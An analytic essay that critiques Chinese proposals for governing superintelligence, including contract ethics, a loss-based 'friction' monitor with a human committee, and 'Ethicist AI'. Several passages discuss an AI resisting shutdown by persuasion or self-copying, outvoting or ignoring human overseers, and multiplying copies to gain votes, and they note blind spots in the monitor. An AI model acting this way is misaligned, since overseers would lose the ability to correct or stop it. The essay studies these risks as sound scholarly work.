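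They would keep risk levels, but they also want regulators to watch how a risk moves from one level to the next and to act while it is small, which is sensible advice. A committee that sees students talking to the chatbot for one hour a night in March and four hours in May knows that their use is growing, which it could not learn from a label of "limited risk".

The comparison fails in the last row. In the tale, medicine is useless once the disease reaches the marrow, yet the authors bring in the law at that stage. If the comparison held, the courts would act too late to help. The authors also don't explain how "mandatory regulation" in the second row differs from law. They may mean that regulators set binding rules early and courts punish offenders later, which would be reasonable. Han Fei is an odd choice of source for a scheme that keeps law until the end, since he wanted rulers to govern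 through clear laws backed by rewards and punishments.

The first row also has a problem. The duke died because he was free to ignore the diagnosis, and ethical guidelines leave a company just as free to ignore a warning. The fragility of ethics is therefore a problem even at the one stage where treatment is easy. The duke's suspicion was also reasonable, because someone who sounds the alarm at every small sign will often be wrong. The authors offer no test for telling an early symptom from a harmless change. The set thresholds that Ma recommends for reopening an ethics review would help.

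Speed is another difficulty. According to the paper, Gavalas went from attachment to death in about two months, and no legislature could work through four stages in that time. The model would be stronger if lawmakers passed rules beforehand that set different requirements for each stage. For example, the rules might require the company to have a person review the case at an early sign and to suspend the service at a later one.

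The tale is also in tension with the criticism of continuity. To justify the model, the authors write that risk develops gradually rather than jumping from nothing to high intensity. They could fairly answer that the marrow is a threshold the illness reaches by small steps, but a believer in continuity could say the same about AI.

### Debts to European philosophers

Yang and his co-authors call the Bian Que model particularly suited to China. Much of the rest of their criticism draws on European thinkers, including Sloterdijk and Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher who distinguishes "hard" from "soft" ethics. Hard ethics concerns what the law should be, and soft ethics concerns what people ought to do beyond what the law requires.

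The authors link this distinction to the turning of ethics into law, and repeat their objection that law can't take over the critical work of ethics. But they disagree with Floridi less than they suggest, because his scheme has room for that work. A philosopher who attacks a bad law is doing hard ethics, and a company that protects its users more than the law requires is practising soft ethics.

They draw more heavily on Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology. They credit his 2020 work with beginning the shift from technological products to technological practices, which is the change of mindset they demand for all of AI ethics. Coeckelbergh approaches technology through hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and so pays attention to what a device comes to mean in someone's life. He connects this with virtue ethics, which focuses more on good character than on rules.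 They want a virtue ethics for the age of superintelligence and find his version too abstract.

They also complain that Coeckelbergh sees ethics as part of innovation but neglects how it can help innovation develop. This complaint reflects their stated aim of building a country strong in science and technology, which gives them a reason to expect ethics to do more than he does.

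## What do Yang and his co-authors propose, and would it work?

Yang and his co-authors want people and intelligent machines to live under a contract that both sides can revise, with a human committee to decide the cases that machines can't. Yang and Zhou (2024) had already called contract ethics "a good choice" in *Superintelligence*, two years before the 2026 report. They thought many people wrongly saw alignment as implanting values in a machine or as a purely technical job. A contract would set limits, but it would also let people and machines shape and understand each other, and take the machines' fate into account.

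In the summary of *ASI: Minority Report* (2025), Yang and his co-writers gave contract ethics part of one sentence, next to a virtue ethics of "dedication". They said more about technical and philosophical responses. Five months later, in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), Yang reviewed these responses and found problems with most of them. "Superalignment", for example, requires the weak to control the strong. He suggested that a superintelligence should take "humans as ends" as its supreme principle. If people ordered it to shut down, it would obey without trying to talk them out of it or copying itself to survive. This describes how people want a superintelligence to behave, but doesn't explain how to build one that does.

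Some of Yang's collaborators doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to prepare for. Liu Yongmou, a philosopher at Renmin University, co-published the Minority Report and later advised on the 2026 report. At the forum where the Minority Report came out, he called superintelligence research a "dangerous fantasy" and dismissed general AI as a marketing ploy, according to Fudan University's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity's Future* (2025). Yang told the same forum that superintelligence was a "tangible reality".

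The contract became the main subject in April 2026. CGAIG's *Fudan Think Tank Report Intelligent-Contract Ethics* (2026) describes an agreement that all parties can always renegotiate "on an equal footing". The July report adds a procedure, some computer code and a timetable.

### What kind of contract?

Yang and colleagues contrast their "positive" contract with a "negative" one, which the parties sign because they have to. For example, countries short of food or afraid of their neighbours form an alliance, which a member may leave once it grows strong enough. A positive contract aims at something the parties want, which the Chinese edition describes as a good life with the help of intelligent tools. In their glossary, the authors trace the negative contract to Thomas Hobbes and the positive one to John Rawls.

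They also distinguish the intelligent contract from the "smart contract" of blockchains, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. A flood insurance program, for instance, pays out when a trusted data source reports a flood. Following the legal scholar Michèle Finck, they point out that such a program can't understand the terms of a contract or check for itself whether the flood happened. It also has no room for interpretation and no proper remedy if something goes wrong, both of which an intelligent contract is supposed to have.

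Yang and his co-authors borrow Hobbes's idea that people escape a war of all against all by giving up some liberty to a common power, the Leviathan. They see superintelligent systems run by multinational companies as a new, "algorithmic" Leviathan. Hobbes's theory is an awkward fit because they need a contract that binds the most powerful party. In Hobbes, the subjects make the covenant with one another, so the sovereign is not a party to it and can't break it.

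The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon is more useful to them. He argues that blaming someone means judging that their conduct has damaged their relationship with others, and changing one's attitude towards them accordingly. Yang and his colleagues want the contract to create firm expectations of machines, so that people have grounds for blame when a system discriminates or invades their privacy. The blame would extend to owners, developers and operators. Citizens could demand an explanation and a part in rewriting the rules.

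### Five steps at a locked door

The authors' own example is a machine that must break down a door to save someone, although a rule protecting property forbids it. Suppose that the machine is a rescue robot and that an old man has collapsed inside his flat. The procedure would run like this:

1. **Capture the situation.** The robot monitors events continuously, hears a cry and finds the door locked.
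2. **Detect "friction".** It measures how badly its predictions are doing. As a first guide to human priorities it uses two public datasets, one from the AI company Anthropic and one from Peking University, which together hold about 330,000 comparisons of preferences.
3. **Isolate the contradiction.** It marks breaking the door as both required and forbidden, and stops.
4. **Let people decide.** A small language model turns the logical symbols into a plain explanation, and a committee rules on it.
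5. **Write the ruling back.** The ruling enters the system as a new axiom.

The third step depends on four-valued logic. In classical logic, a statement is either true or false, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Four-valued logic adds the values "both" and "neither", so a system can label a contradiction and prevent it from making the rest of its reasoning unreliable.

Before calling the committee, the system looks for a higher level at which the two rules amount to the same thing. It does this with a form of homotopy type theory, a branch of mathematics that treats equality as a path between two points. Qiu Dejun, one of the report's twelve authors, wrote *Formalization of Dynamic Contract Ethics for Superintelligence* (2026) with Li. They found that homotopy type theory and class algebra, the system behind the "both" label, are each too rigid alone, because both require consistency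 everywhere while a contract has to change. They therefore combine the two and attempt an implementation in Coq, a program for checking proofs. Coq can confirm that the reasoning follows the rules, but not that somebody has translated "respect for property" correctly into symbols.

The Multi-stakeholder AI Ethics Committee would be the highest authority on such conflicts. Its lawyers would check that a ruling is lawful, its AI scientists would trace what the machine did, and members of the public would help make the result acceptable. Its philosophers would examine the assumptions behind the conflict. In this case, they might ask what the property rule is for. If the rule is there to protect the man who lives behind the door, he would presumably want the robot to break the door.

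That is a good use of a philosopher, but the old man may die while the committee meets. A robot that stops has in practice followed the property rule. Yang and colleagues say the "both" label gives people time to step in, but they set no deadline and no default for emergencies. The committee could fix this by ruling on common emergencies in advance and reviewing the robot's conduct afterwards.

The last step also needs more work. If engineers add "break the door to save a life" but leave the property rule unchanged, the next robot will face the same contradiction. The committee has to write an exception into the property rule and specify how likely it must be that a life is in danger before the robot breaks the door, since the cry may have come from a television.

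### Measuring friction

The whole procedure depends on the second step, because the committee sees only what the system flags. The authors' code compares two language models, the one in use and a reference model that stands for ideal conditions. Each model has a "loss" for every word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, so it is high when the word was unexpected. The system subtracts one loss from the other and adds up the differences:

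friction = sum of (current model's loss − reference model's loss)

If the total passes a threshold, set at 0.5 in the sample code, the system stops and starts an audit. Here is a case with invented numbers:

| Word | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Third | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

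The total of 0.6 is over the threshold, so the audit begins.

This kind of sum grows as a conversation gets longer. If the current model does worse by only 0.01 per word, the sum sets off the alarm at the 51st word, whatever the subject. The authors mention a time window in a footnote, but the sample code doesn't include one. Using an average per word would easily fix this.

The assumption that surprise indicates a moral conflict is harder to repair. An unfamiliar dialect can surprise a model without raising any moral question, and a familiar wrong may not surprise it. Suppose a hiring assistant has read thousands of letters that turn down older applicants with the same polite excuse. It predicts the next one easily, and if the reference model does too, the friction is close to zero and the letter goes out.

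Training the reference model on the preference datasets, so that it assigns the excuse a low probability, would make the problem worse. If the current model's loss is 0.4 and the reference model's is 2.0, the difference is −1.6, which lowers the friction score. The formula responds when the current model's loss is higher than the reference model's, but repeated exposure to a wrong lowers the current model's loss. The authors could count differences in both directions, or add a second detector that looks for unfair treatment directly. I expect any serious version to need the second detector, because both models can miss the same unfair treatment.

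Yang and his co-authors call their measure "epiplexity", a term from a 2026 paper by Marc Finzi and colleagues. They quote a definition of it as the structured information that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. A chemistry textbook contains a lot of this information but poses no moral dilemma.

### Ethicist AI

The five steps deal with individual conflicts. For disputes about the contract itself, Yang and colleagues propose "Ethicist AI", a system that supervises the contract and arbitrates when its terms are unclear, clash or stop working. In the Chinese edition, they admit that in 2025 Ethicist AI was only an idea, with no formal expression. It now has three layers.

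The first layer maps people's moral judgements. If people from many cultures rate how wrong theft is, their answers may form one connected cluster, which suggests a shared view. Answers about abortion may form two separate clusters, and Ethicist AI would then allow for both views in the contract. This is a sensible way to find disagreement, but a single cluster shows only that people agree, and they can agree on something wrong, as a survey in many past societies might have found them agreeing that slavery was acceptable.

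The second layer arbitrates between claims that are equally legitimate. In the authors' example, a medical AI gives priority to rescuing the young, while a religious AI treats all lives as equal. Ethicist AI looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. The authors suggest that this might mean putting the young first in 80% of cases and the elderly first in 20%, with those rescued first owing some future service to the elderly.

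They don't derive these figures. To do so they would need to say what each side can choose and how much it values each result. Suppose, with invented values, that the two AIs must name the same patient or nobody is rescued, and that the religious AI argues for the older one:

| | Religious AI names the young patient | Religious AI names the old patient |
|---|---|---|
| Medical AI names the young patient | Medical 4, religious 1 | 0 for both |
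| Medical AI names the old patient | 0 for both | Medical 1, religious 4 |

This game has an equilibrium in which the medical AI names the young patient 80% of the time and the religious AI names the old one 80% of the time. In 68% of cases they disagree and nobody is rescued. The two could avoid this by agreeing to follow a shared lottery. Once both follow it, neither gains by defecting alone, but this is true whether the odds are 80/20, 50/50 or 99/1, so the lottery's stability doesn't determine which odds to use.

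The authors offer 80/20 only as a form the solution "may take". People could set the ratio by a vote or a theory of fair bargaining and use game theory to check that it holds. They would still have to justify it to the patients, who took no part in the bargain and might wake up owing a service.

The third layer tests the contract against extreme events, such as contact with aliens or the exhaustion of the world's resources. If the terms break down, Ethicist AI calls all the parties to a new negotiation rather than rewriting the terms itself. This is the most attractive part of the design, because it limits what the supervising machine can do.

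### Rollout and targets

The plan runs for three years from a starting date that the authors leave open:

- **Months 0 to 6:** load the two datasets and draw up first contract terms for sensitive fields such as hospitals and finance.
- **Months 6 to 18:** run pilots in countries with well-developed digital governance, using UNESCO's method for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems.
- **Months 18 to 36:** expand worldwide, sharing anonymized records of ethical friction through UNESCO's expert networks.

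The system should catch more than 90% of frictions, and its explanations should be clear enough for the committee to understand and decide in more than 95% of cases. Yang and colleagues report no test or pilot of the scheme, and CGAIG mentions none in its announcement of July 2026. (The government trial that began in June 2026 concerns China's ethics review rules.)

A system could reach the first target by flagging everything. The authors plan to watch whether it calls on people too often, but they set no limit. If a company's chatbots held ten million conversations a day and the system flagged only one in 100,000, the committee would still receive 100 cases a day. To calculate the 90%, somebody would also have to find the conflicts the system missed. The second target measures whether the members understand a case, which is worth knowing, but they can understand it perfectly and still decide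 badly.

### Equal votes and the last word

Yang and colleagues imagine a future society of people enhanced by AI, technical guardians of the contract, and residents of "ecological reserves" who refuse enhancement. Whenever the parties revise the contract, a reserve resident's vote counts the same as a superintelligence's. Yang and colleagues argue on practical grounds that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which a superintelligence stronger than humanity would have no reason to obey.

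Elsewhere in the report they promise that humanity will keep the ultimate decision-making power. The two promises can conflict, since a superintelligence with a real vote might help outvote the people who want to switch it off. Yang's 2025 principle adds to the conflict, because an AI that must shut down on command is hardly an equal party.

The best defence is to divide the work, as states do between parliaments and courts. People and machines would vote on the terms, and the human committee would apply them. Human voters would far outnumber a few superintelligences. But software can be copied, and a company that ran a million copies of one system might claim a million votes. A majority could then abolish the committee. To prevent that, the contract would need a clause that only people can change, so people and machines would not have equal votes on the most important question, whether to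 keep the committee.

Equality doesn't solve the problem of force either. A superintelligence strong enough to ignore a command could also ignore a vote it has lost. The authors found the same weakness in the negative contract, where the strong member leaves. In CGAIG's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), an announcement of Yang's book on the subject, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang praises the work but warns that all the response strategies "may prove ineffective".

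### Can a machine be a party?

A contract normally needs parties who can take on obligations. Yang and colleagues write that AI is not a subject in the legal or ethical sense. It is therefore unclear who signs on the machine's side.

They reply that theirs is a "co-existence contract", concerned less with exchanging rights and duties than with looking after the relationship between people and AI. The companies could be the missing party, since the authors extend blame to owners, developers and operators, and a company can pay compensation and change a product. This version is workable, but it is an agreement among people about machines, much like ordinary regulation, and doesn't require a superintelligence to be a party to it.

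Yang could also answer that the contract is meant for future AI, while the denial applies only to today's. He told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that people should see humanoid robots as "potential others", and a being with its own standpoint might one day keep a promise. That answer would defend the philosophy but undermine the timetable, because pilots that begin six months after the start would have to use machines that can't promise anything.

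### Value symbiosis

*The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xia 2025) starts from machines that do have something at stake. Xia Yonghong, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University's Zhuhai campus, thinks engineers can't simply load human values into a machine, because much of what people know is skill that nobody has written down. In an example he borrows from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robot goes into a room to fetch a battery, but a bomb is on the same cart and the robot wheels out both. An improved robot is still working through the consequences of its actions, including irrelevant ones, when the bomb explodes.

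Xia's remedy is a machine with a vulnerable body, which would have to care about some things more than others to survive. Such a machine would form its own values, and these might be hostile to people. He therefore proposes "value symbiosis", which rests on the principles of mutual benefit and mutual recognition. The first means that people and machines each do better when the other flourishes. The second means that each accepts the other as valuable in itself.

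He would keep people and machines from competing by giving them different work and different places to live, such as the desert for machines and sunny fields for people. He would also keep machines dependent on people by keeping the electricity supply under human control and making sure that no superintelligence becomes more versatile than people.

This gives a machine a reason to stay in the relationship, which the intelligent contract doesn't. A vulnerable machine with interests of its own is also a more plausible party to an agreement. But Xia's safeguard is hard to combine with superintelligence, since a system that far surpasses people could presumably learn to run a power station. Unlike Xia, Yang and colleagues offer a procedure for disputes. Xia acknowledges that his solution may bring new risks, including the decline of human abilities. He doesn't choose between alignment and symbiosis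 because he thinks they suit different stages of technology.

*An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment* responds to schemes like Xia's by arguing that values built from the bottom up can't replace norms set from above. It proposes one general norm, that people and machines should live together in a way that could hold for everyone. Every more specific goal can be revised, but anyone who wants to change one must give the fullest possible reasons.

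This norm is too general to settle whether a robot should break down a door, but it would require the committee to explain its ruling and whoever proposed the 80/20 rule to defend the figures. Yang already has such a norm, "humans as ends". He and his co-authors could place it above the contract so that no vote could remove it, but they would then have to give up the claim that people and machines negotiate as equals.
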